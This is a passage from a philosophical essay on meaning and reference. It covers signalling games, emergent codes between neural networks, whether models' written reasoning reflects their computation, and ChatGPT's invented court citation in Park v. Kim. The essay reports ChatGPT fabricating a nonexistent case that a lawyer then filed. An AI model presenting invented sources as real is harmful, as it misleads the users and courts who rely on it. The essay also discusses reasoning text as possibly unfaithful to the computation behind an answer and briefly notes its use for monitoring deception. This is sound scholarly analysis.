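log₂( P(state given signal) / P(state) )

Suppose the sexton has learned to show one lantern for three-quarters of land attacks and a quarter of sea attacks. The routes are equally likely, so one lantern raises the probability of a land attack from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers that of a sea attack to 0.25. Measured in bits, the signal carries log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58, for land and log₂ 0.5, or −1, for sea. Weighting each figure by the state's probability after the signal gives an average of 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits.

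| Probability of a land attack after one lantern | Bits for land | Bits for sea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | −∞ | 1 |

We can measure a signal's information about the receiver's act in the same way. But we can't tell from either figure whether the players are succeeding. If Revere always gave the wrong warning, one lantern would still carry a full bit about the route and a full bit about what he would do. Skyrms says that when the players' interests coincide, they have communicated successfully if the receiver acts as he would have if he had seen the state himself.

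### Reports and instructions

One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land" or "warn people about the land route". Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, favours the second reading for many simple signals. In a language game that Wittgenstein invented, a child learns to bring a slab when a builder calls "slab!" Wallis argues that the child can learn this by linking the sound to an activity, without taking the sound to stand for slabs. Similarly, a vervet monkey's alarm call may prompt other monkeys to climb without representing a predator to them.

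In the two-state game, nothing favours either reading, because each state has exactly one right act. A larger game might favour one. If the sexton could also see whether the soldiers had cannon, but Revere still had only two warnings to give, the sexton would have no reason to signal the difference. The signals would then group the states by what Revere should do. If instead Revere sometimes had a horse and sometimes a boat, he might respond to one lantern differently on different nights. All his responses would suit a land attack, so treating the signal as a report would be more natural.

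It is also unclear how such a signal could be false. If one lantern raises the probability of a land attack to 0.75 and the British come by sea, Skyrms would say the signal carried misinformation. But it wasn't wrong the way a false statement is, just as a forecast of a 75 per cent chance of rain isn't wrong merely because the day stays dry.

Shea and his co-authors therefore add a second kind of content, called functional content. A signal has it only when selection or learning is keeping the players' habits stable. The signal's functional content is then the state or states in which the response to it benefits both players and so helps sustain those habits.

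In their example, male animals make a costly display to attract females, who benefit from mating only with high-quality males. Of every twelve males, three are of high quality and always display, and three of the nine low-quality males also display. (These proportions follow from their figures.) The females accept half of the males that display. On Skyrms's account, all the display does is raise the probability that a male is of high quality from one in four to one in two. But the display benefits both the male and the female only when the male is of high quality, so its functional content is "high quality", and it is false whenever a low-quality male makes it.

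Training a neural network is also a process of selection, so the signals in a code that two networks develop could have functional content and be false by the same standard. But while the networks are still learning, their signals can carry information without having functional content, and such signals cannot be false.

### Agents that succeeded on noise

Researchers have trained networks to communicate about photographs, and *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) gives a good reason to be cautious about translating the networks' symbols into English. It repeats an earlier experiment in which two networks, a sender and a receiver, saw the same two pictures, perhaps of a beaver and a bayonet. The sender chose one of 100 symbols to indicate the target picture, and the receiver had to pick out that picture. Both got a reward if the receiver was right. In a harder version, the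 receiver saw different pictures of the same two kinds of thing, which should have encouraged the networks to use a symbol for beavers in general.

The researchers measured how similar each network's internal states were for every pair of test pictures, then compared these patterns of similarity across networks. After successful training on the first game, the sender's and receiver's patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the image data the networks received. The sender represented two similar-looking avocados as quite different, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly the same.

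Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. Guessing would succeed half the time, but networks trained on the first game succeeded 95 per cent of the time and those trained on the harder version 87 per cent. When the researchers made the other patch of noise the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of the pairs. The symbols therefore seem to encode a comparison of the two inputs in some respect that people wouldn't notice, such as which has more of a certain low-level pattern. A later paper, *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), suggests that agents can win such games by computing something like a code number from the pixels.

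On this account, the symbols have meaning for the networks because they enable the receiver to find the target, but they don't mean "beaver". The test doesn't completely rule out sensitivity to kinds of things, however. Networks trained on the harder version chose correctly 83 per cent of the time when sender and receiver saw different photographs, so they must often have compared features that different pictures of the same kind of thing share.

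### Private codes and shared codes

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained groups of ten neural networks in which half always spoke and half always listened. In one game with photographs, the groups succeeded 98 per cent of the time, but two speakers shown the same scene chose the same symbol less than 2 per cent of the time. Each listener had learned every speaker's private code. When all ten networks took turns at both roles and also learned to imitate the symbols they received, success rose to over 99 per cent and agreement on symbols to 94 per cent.

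Machines in the group with fixed speakers and listeners communicated successfully with almost none of the shared convention that Lewis thought gives a sentence its meaning. But newcomers learned a shared code faster. In a colour game, a new network needed about 10,000 turns to learn the code of the least uniform groups, but fewer than 5,000 for the most uniform.

Even the shared symbols didn't match human words. In a game with photographs of celebrities, one symbol tended to go with smiling, young, blond faces, and another with male, grey-haired faces that were not young. People had labelled the photographs with these attributes, but the networks received only the images, so the symbols might track some other feature common in such faces.

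The codes in *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) come from language models, which can already use English. Two models had to treat a cube-shaped alien. The observer could see its symptoms and act on it, and the specialist had the list of remedies. When they could send 2,000 characters in a round, they wrote English and nearly always succeeded. With 150 characters they usually failed, but they did better if they could discuss their messages between rounds. One pair of GPT-5.4 agents agreed on codes such as "@L12gA", which meant that the observer should sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left, and then let it fade.

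In this game, reports and instructions are easier to tell apart than in Lewis's. The observer doesn't know the remedies, so its messages describe symptoms, and the specialist can't see the alien, so its messages tell the observer what to do. The messages can also be false or mistaken by the standards of the agents' own task, for example if the observer reports the wrong symptom.

A person who intercepted "@L12gA" would probably not understand it, but the code draws on human language. "L" comes from "left", "g" from "gentle" and "12" from our way of writing numbers. The agents had also discussed the code in words beforehand. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced the observer with a new one that had seen earlier messages and actions but none of the explanations. The new observer could still use the code, and on average it did better the more rounds it had seen. It asked about unfamiliar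 symbols, as in "P7?", and asked less often about expressions it could work out from their parts. So the agents may have started the code by agreement, but a new user could learn it partly from how others used it, much as the players with urns do.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoided human language almost entirely. Each of their two agents could see only its own state but needed to know its partner's, so they learned to send signals about their own states. When the environment echoed an agent's signal back to it, the agent also learned to detect differences between the echo and the signal it had meant to send. The agent can therefore register one kind of error, a signal garbled on the way. The result doesn't show that the agent can detect a correctly transmitted signal that misdescribes its state. Wu and Xiao say they leave open whether such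 agents have experiences.

### Text that precedes an answer

Many current language models write a long passage before they answer a question. Developers often train them to do this by checking their answers automatically and making the text that preceded a correct answer more likely. The passage usually reads like someone's rough working, with remarks such as "wait" and "aha", so readers naturally assume it records how the model reached its answer.

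Like activations that a probe can read, such a passage can carry information about an answer without helping to produce it. Calcott and colleagues make the same distinction for signals. Suppose the sexton also lit matching candles in a back room, where Revere couldn't see them, whenever he lit his lanterns. By Skyrms's measure, the candles would carry as much information about Revere's warning as the lanterns, but putting them out wouldn't affect the warning.

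Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling models' reasoning text "thoughts", noting that it may read like human reasoning partly because people wanted it to. DeepSeek first trained a version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, and that version's reasoning text mixed English and Chinese. Before releasing R1, the company added data and filtering steps to make the text easier to read. These changes don't by themselves show that the English text describes the model's computation any better than the mixed text did.

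Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that "aha" can't signal a sudden realisation in a model, because the model has no internal state of the relevant kind and the only difference at the next step is that the text now contains "aha". This goes too far, because a model's activations depend on everything it has written so far and could register an earlier mistake before it writes "aha". Researchers would have to test whether they do. The objection is stronger against treating "aha" as evidence of a realisation, since a model can also write the word because people often write it at such points.

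### Directions for the wrong maze

Ordinary prose is hard to check step by step, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. They trained small networks from scratch to find a route through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Some of the networks also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search procedure, before giving the route. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached. For each cell, it adds the number of steps taken from the start and the estimated number remaining, then explores the cell with the lowest total. If the start is at column 1, row 3 and the goal is at column 2, row 5, the record begins with "create 1 3 c0 c3", where c0 means no steps taken so far and c3 means an estimated three to go. A program can replay the record and check whether every step is legal.

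The researchers trained one network on mazes and routes alone, and another on mazes with correct search records. For a third, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with its correct route but the search record from a different maze. Each network learned from 500,000 examples.

| What came between the maze and the route in training | Correct routes, same type of maze | Correct routes, cave-like mazes | Valid records among correct routes, same type |
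|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Record for that maze | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Record for another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |

The third network never wrote a valid record, but it found slightly more routes than the second. The difference was much larger for networks trained on mazes with loops and open spaces. On new mazes of that type, the network trained on mismatched records found 89 per cent of the routes, compared with 56 per cent for the one trained on correct records.

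This is strong evidence that a network can benefit from writing text whose apparent content is irrelevant to the problem. It is weaker evidence about networks that learned from correct records. A single illegal step makes a record invalid, but the network may still have relied on the rest, as a person might after one slip in pages of working. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records, shuffling a small share made the network worse, and shuffling a large share made it better again. They concluded that consistency matters more than correctness. But we would also expect the initial drop if a network trained mostly on correct records had come to rely on their content.

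Further training weakened the link between the text and the answer. The researchers rewarded the networks for correct routes, regardless of what the networks wrote beforehand. The network trained on correct records of the more open mazes went from 56 to 89 per cent correct on mazes of that type, but the share of its correct routes that followed a valid record fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

### What the working means to the model

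Results from larger models are mixed. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes and got largely similar results. They report that a 2026 study by Bhambri and colleagues found much the same for question answering. Other researchers treat reasoning text as evidence of deliberation or even deception, which would make it useful for monitoring a model. Kambhampati and colleagues deny only that people can read such text as an explanation of the answer, and they make an exception for research on how it helps the model itself.

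A model's reasoning text probably does sometimes contribute to its answer in the way it appears to. When a model multiplies two large numbers, it may write down the partial products and then add them. If someone changed a digit in one of these products and the final answer changed to match, the written number would stand for that product in the model's calculation, as it does for a reader. The maze results give no reason to expect this test to fail in every case, but they show why it is necessary even when every line of the working looks right.

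For the network trained on mismatched records, "create 1 3 c0 c3" doesn't describe the maze it is solving. A person who knows the notation can call the line false, because the search couldn't have started there. But training never selected the network's use of such lines for tracking the current maze, so on a functional account they aren't false for the network. They may help only because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it chooses a route. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the text acts as some kind of scaffold.

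The validity test can't rule out that the network uses its choice of irrelevant steps as a private code, as the image networks used symbols that had nothing to do with beavers. To check, researchers could wait until the network is about to give its route, then replace its record with one it wrote for a different maze. If its answers stayed as accurate as before, it didn't need any information from those particular steps. If they got worse, the network was using the record, though not in the way the words describe.

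## A citation of a court case that does not exist

In September 2023 a New York lawyer, Jae Lee, filed a brief that cited a decision, "Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services", and gave its place in the law reports as "114 A.D.3d 947 (3d Dep't 2014)". The decision does not exist; ChatGPT had made it up. These facts come from *Park v. Kim* (2024), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with the brief.

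Lee's client, Minhye Park, had brought a medical malpractice suit, according to Bloomberg's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* (2024). A lower court dismissed it because Park repeatedly disobeyed orders to hand over evidence, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal for the same reason, so the invented case didn't decide the outcome. But Lee's brief cited only two decisions, and the judges couldn't find the invented one. On 20 November they ordered Park to supply a copy within a week. On 29 November Lee answered that she was "unable to furnish" it.

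She explained that she had wanted a case showing that compensation should be based on the minimum wage when an injured worker has no income records. She thought the rule was uncontroversial but couldn't find a case, so she asked ChatGPT, which had once helped her find sources for an antique furniture key. She said she hadn't cited any specific reasoning from the case. The judges found that she had neither read the decision nor checked that it existed, and referred her to the court's Grievance Panel.

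### Wrong about a case, or about nothing

Part of a citation gives the decision's location. "A.D.3d" is the third series of reports from New York's Appellate Division, 114 is the volume, 947 is the page, and "3d Dep't" is the Third Department, one of the court's branches. The series and the branch are real, but the full citation, which should lead to one decision, leads to none.

So the citation failed to refer. It could not misrepresent a decision, because there was no decision for it to be wrong about, whereas the chatbot's sentence about incompleteness was wrong about Peano. The New York judge Ozzi, in *Grymes Dev. Co. v Fodera*, describes an AI "hallucination" as the production of "false or misleading information", which covers both kinds of failure. The difference can matter in court. In January 2026, in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, the Third Department itself ruled on a brief that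 cited six non-existent cases. According to the text published by the New York State courts, the defendant claimed that these were citation or formatting errors, but the court concluded that the cases were fabricated. If a lawyer has a real decision on her desk and swaps two digits of the page number, her citation is still about that decision but gives the wrong page. The digits alone don't show whether this happened, so we need to know where the citation came from.

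When the chatbot wrote "Orrin is the taller tower", it coined a name for a tower on the screen. It did not coin a name in the citation, because a citation is meant to repeat the name a decision already has, and here there was no decision. "Bourguignon" did acquire a use later, when Bloomberg's reporter wrote about "the phony Bourguignon case", but by then people were using the name for the invented case.

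The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong would have said that the citation refers to an object. He held that things can have properties without existing, so the golden mountain is golden and the round square is both round and square. On this view, Bourguignon is a 2014 decision that does not exist. This may explain how people can discuss it. To explain what was wrong with citing it, we also have to say that a brief presents the decisions it cites as existing.

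Bertrand Russell avoided positing non-existent objects by analysing such descriptions as claims about what exists. On his analysis, the citation means roughly that there is exactly one decision with that name at that page, and that it supports the point about the minimum wage. This claim is meaningful but false, because there is no such decision. The citation therefore fails to refer, but the brief still misrepresents what is in the law reports, and would do so even if Lee was right about the minimum wage. This fits the judges' description of the brief as presenting "a false statement of law".

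A citation can purport to refer to a case even when no such case exists. Readers can tell from its form what to look for and what would count as not finding it. In this case, the citation led three judges to search, set a deadline and wait for a reply.

### Does the chatbot's citation picture anything?

In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the philosophy blogger anotherpanacea uses the Bourguignon citation to separate three questions about language models. The first is whether a model's sentences can refer to the world. Anotherpanacea argues that they often can, through the same kind of conventions and chains of use as the name "Peano". The second is whether the model can reliably tell if its words refer, and anotherpanacea argues that it can't. The third is whether anything can make the system answer for its failures, which anotherpanacea thinks only a wider arrangement of software, people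 and institutions can do. The essay's claim is only that a model's sentences can enter human practices as claims about Paris and turn out true or false there, not that the model means "Paris" as a speaker does.

Carl Sachs, who interprets Sellars's picturing as cycles of feedback, asked anotherpanacea a harder question. On Sellars's view, a language describes the world only if its sentences are inferentially connected and its tokens vary reliably with how things are. A chatbot's legal prose can have the inferential connections without the reliable variation. "Bourguignon applied the minimum wage" supports "the board should apply it here" whether or not there was such a decision.

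The essay answers that a bare model, one without tools, doesn't picture the world. It inherits the results of other people's contact with the world but can't itself check a claim against the thing that would confirm or defeat it. Predicting the next token doesn't require that a case name match a real decision. But a model connected to a case database, a camera or a laboratory instrument may become part of a larger system whose tokens are corrected by things in the world, and that system may picture the world.

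Sellars's robot has a receiver, which the bare model lacks. Like the model, the robot prints predictions, such as thunder after lightning, but what its receiver later picks up can overturn the pattern behind them. ChatGPT continued a legal argument with a citation, as such arguments usually continue, but it had no receiver that could detect that the decision did not exist.

The essay probably draws the line too sharply, though. *Mata v. Avianca* is a real 2023 decision, which the judges in Lee's case quoted. If the judge in *Mata* had ruled differently, people would have written different things about it, and a model trained on their texts would print different sentences. The model's sentences are connected to the decision through other writers, but a historian's sentences are connected to Julius Caesar in the same way. A bare model may therefore picture well-documented things at second hand,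 as they stood when its training ended. The Bourguignon citation had no such connection to a decision, although it looked just like citations that do.

The essay also shifts from whether a model pictures the world to whether people should trust it. A model's sentences could match the law reports for the right causal reasons even if the reader had no way to know this. Looking up a citation can improve both the match and the reader's reasons for trusting it.

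### One search of a case database

Suppose a chatbot connected to a case database receives Lee's question. (Real products differ in their details.) Sellars distinguished transitions into language, within language, and from language to action.

| Step | What happens | Closest transition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lawyer types her question | From one speaker's words to another's |
| 2 | The model drafts "Matter of Bourguignon, 114 A.D.3d 947" | Within language |
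| 3 | The model writes a search command, and software runs it | Out of language |
| 4 | The database checks its index and returns "no match" | Into language |
| 5 | The model drops the citation and searches for "minimum wage" and "no prior income" | Within language, then out |
| 6 | The database returns a real decision, and the model cites it | Into language, then within |

Step 3 fits well. The model prints a command and the software carries it out, much as Sellars's robot acts on its "I shall" sentences. The search is an action even though it doesn't change anything in the courts, just as turning your head to see what is behind you is an action.

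The match is looser at step 4. In Sellars's examples, something non-linguistic, such as a ripe tomato or an echo, leads to a token, whereas a database returns text that somebody entered. For most subjects this is a large difference, since a web page about Peano only passes on what its author believed. But court decisions are themselves texts. At step 6, the record may be a copy of the decision the citation names, which would bring the model closer to the decision than a weather report brings its reader to the weather.

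"No match" is harder to interpret. A decision that doesn't exist can't cause anything. The state of the index causes the reply, and it would cause the same reply if the staff had forgotten to add a real decision. The reply is therefore good evidence about the law reports only if people keep the database complete. Sellars also held that statements containing "not" rule out certain pictures rather than picturing anything themselves. "There is no such case" does this by removing the cited case from the picture.

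Step 5 depends on how the model was trained, because receiving a record doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. The robot program that Xie and Alanwar tested sometimes ignored its instructions altogether. For Sellars, a system's regular habits connect its tokens with objects, and here those habits are spread across the model, the search software and the people who maintain the database. If the whole arrangement pictures the law reports, disconnecting the database would stop it from picturing new decisions, even though the model would be unchanged.

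A real case may not support the point it is cited for, so the model has to respond to what the decision says as well as to its presence in the index. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford studied leading AI tools for legal research in work that circulated in 2024 and appeared in 2025. Anotherpanacea reports that they found substantial rates of factual hallucination, which varied by product and task. Being sold for legal work therefore didn't make a tool reliable, though the products studied are now about two years old. The blogger writes that their own tools would now catch a mistake like the Bourguignon citation, but that is one user's experience, and a case's existence is the easiest thing about it to check.

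Court records show that invented citations continued to reach judges, but not how often tools produce them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case* describes *Park v. Kim* as the thirteenth such case the blog had learned of in a year. In *LeTennier*, two years later, the lawyer estimated that 90 per cent of his citations were accurate. The court called this "simply unacceptable" even if true, in a passage quoted at the top of The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defense Counsel Estimated That 90% of the Citations He Used Were Accurate* (2026). The 90 per cent figure is the lawyer's guess about his own filings, and a tool's error rate would also have to include the mistakes that careful lawyers removed before filing.

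### What Lee took on by citing the case

In Robert Brandom's account of language, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, and other people can ask her to justify it. By citing Bourguignon, Lee committed herself to the claims that the decision existed and that it supported her argument. If someone challenges a claim, the speaker has to give reasons for it, withdraw it, or refer the challenger to someone else, as a person does when she repeats a fact from an encyclopedia and says where she read it.

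The judges' order of 20 November was a challenge of this kind. Lee couldn't produce the decision, so she named ChatGPT as her source and mentioned its earlier help with the furniture key. If another lawyer had read the decision and told her about it, the judges could have asked that lawyer for a copy, but ChatGPT had none.

Court rules make part of this commitment explicit. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. The Second Circuit held that this requires her, at least, to read the decisions she relies on. Lee suggested the court warn lawyers to be careful with the new technology, but the judges thought a licensed lawyer didn't need a special rule to know that her filings must be accurate. Even so, a judge in the Southern District of New York has since explicitly allowed lawyers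 to use ChatGPT but required them to verify every source they cite.

### Following norms and arguing about them

Could a model itself undertake such a commitment? In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A program that captions pictures of tigers with "there is a tiger" conforms to a norm. Someone who participates in the norm can also offer it as a reason, ask others for their reasons, and dispute whether it applies. If you mistake my large tabby cat for a tiger, I can explain why you are wrong, and you can defend what you said or take it back. Children learn to talk partly through exchanges like this. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts at speech by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some correction or clarification.

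Schlangen argues that even a very accurate program may need correcting, because people often disagree about which norms to accept and we can't assume that a single set is correct. In *Nix v. Hedden*, a real decision of 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although biologically they fit better under fruit. A program could learn to match either usage from labelled examples, but the parties were arguing about which usage should count.

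In 2022 Schlangen thought that language systems could only conform. Today's chatbots give reasons when users challenge them and often withdraw a claim, so it is harder to tell from a conversation whether a system is only conforming. His point about consequences has held up better. Since a system can't suffer the consequences of being wrong, he argues, the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for its "commitments". He also notes that search engines send people to sources with their own reputations, and that a language model breaks this link by answering directly. The Bourguignon citation seemed to restore the link by pointing to a court's authority, but the case did not exist.

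Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains meaning through inference rather than starting from reference. They emphasise material inferences, which people accept because of what the words are about rather than because of logical form. Examples are "This is an apple, so it is a fruit" and "I have twenty dollars, so I can buy this twenty-dollar paperback", though a logician would want to add to the second that a shop is selling the book. Models learn such inferences from text without anyone programming the rules.

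Brandom's own position, which he calls strong inferentialism, includes the circumstances in which someone may properly make a claim, such as seeing that a light is red. Hyper-inferentialism leaves perception out. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that text-only models may fit only hyper-inferentialism, but they think this doesn't harm their argument because it can extend to models that process images. The invented citation suggests that the limitation matters more than they allow. ChatGPT got the inferential role of a citation right, because it supplied one where the argument needed an authority. But a citation is proper only in certain circumstances, which include the existence of the cited decision, and ChatGPT got those wrong. Access to the law reports might have helped with that, but the ability to process images wouldn't have.

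Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for language models is a kind of consensus, partly grounded in the human feedback used in training. But even if every rater had approved the Bourguignon citation, the decision would still not exist. They could reply that the consensus should include people who have looked it up. That is a better standard, but those people's findings depend on what is in the law reports.

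### Ready for someone else's commitment

In Brandom's theory, speakers have to answer for the inferences they make, so a model could make all the usual inferences and still lack commitments. Tanner Leighton addresses this gap in *Do LLMs Speak?*, calling models norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, hears about the Louvre, and says he meant Paris, Texas. The chatbot apologises and tells him about a replica Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. It is norm-sensitive because it has adjusted to the norms of conversation. A norm-responsible speaker would also recognise the first answer as her own, defend or withdraw it for reasons she understood, and bear the consequences of being wrong. Leighton notes that a chatbot corrected about the capital of Australia may make the same mistake in a new conversation.

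Leighton calls a model's outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as commitments in a discussion even though the model hasn't committed itself to anything. The invented citation fits this description, because the chatbot produced something in the right form to support a legal claim, and Lee made the claim by putting it in her brief. On Leighton's view, developers are responsible for how they train a model, deployers for where and with what safeguards they offer it, and users for how far they rely on it.

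Leighton doesn't think written reasoning or stored memories change this. A model may retrieve text it produced last week, but that text only affects what it writes next, and the model doesn't treat it as binding. The evidence for this is thin, since Leighton describes typical behaviour and doesn't report experiments. We could test part of the claim by checking whether a chatbot that encounters a citation it invented withdraws both the citation and everything based on it. Leighton would say that even a chatbot that did this perfectly would lack the awareness of being bound. He calls this gap conceptual and says better training won't close it, but he also limits his argument to current systems, which makes it easier to defend.

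Brandom's account seems to require less self-awareness. You undertake a commitment by doing something that entitles others to hold you to it, whatever you think about yourself at the time. Users already hold chatbots to what they said earlier in a conversation. But if a chatbot can't justify a claim, users can only ask again, complain or stop using it, while the judges in Lee's case could do much more.

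### Sanctions and correction

One objection to finding a claim about a court case in the chatbot's words is that courts punish people, so perhaps only a person made the claim. The Second Circuit referred Lee to its Grievance Panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, translated into Korean if necessary. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *LeTennier* the court fined the lawyer $5,000 over the invented cases, and also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. anotherpanacea argues that Lee was answerable because she had been admitted to the bar and had skipped the procedures that lawyers must follow. A chatbot has no such position to lose.

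The objection is right about who was accountable, but it doesn't show that the citation purported to refer to a case only after Lee filed it. There were at least two tokens of the citation, one in the chatbot's window and one in the brief. If Lee had looked up the first token and found no case, it would have failed in the same way without a court being involved.

Accountability to other people and correction by the world can each occur without the other. The lawyer in *LeTennier* was accountable throughout, yet NYSBA reports that many of the fake cases appeared in filings made after someone had pointed out the problem, so the risk of punishment didn't make those filings match the law reports. The chatbot with the database isn't accountable, since nobody could fine it for citing Bourguignon, but its search still removes the citation from the draft. The duty to read cited decisions connects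 accountability and correction, because it requires a person the court can punish to check what she writes against the reports.

Leighton allows for both when he sets out what entitles people to treat a statement as being about the world. Other people must be able to challenge it, it must be open to revision, and observations, instrument readings and failed actions must be able to count against it. But he then explains misrepresentation as the loss of this entitlement, and denies that it is a failure to correspond to the world. The dates in Lee's case are awkward for this account. She filed the brief on 9 September, and the judges didn't ask for a copy of the decision until 20 November. Nobody had challenged the citation in those ten weeks, but it was no better then than afterwards. Leighton could say that the norms of legal practice required Lee to withdraw it from the first day, but they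 required this because there was no such decision.
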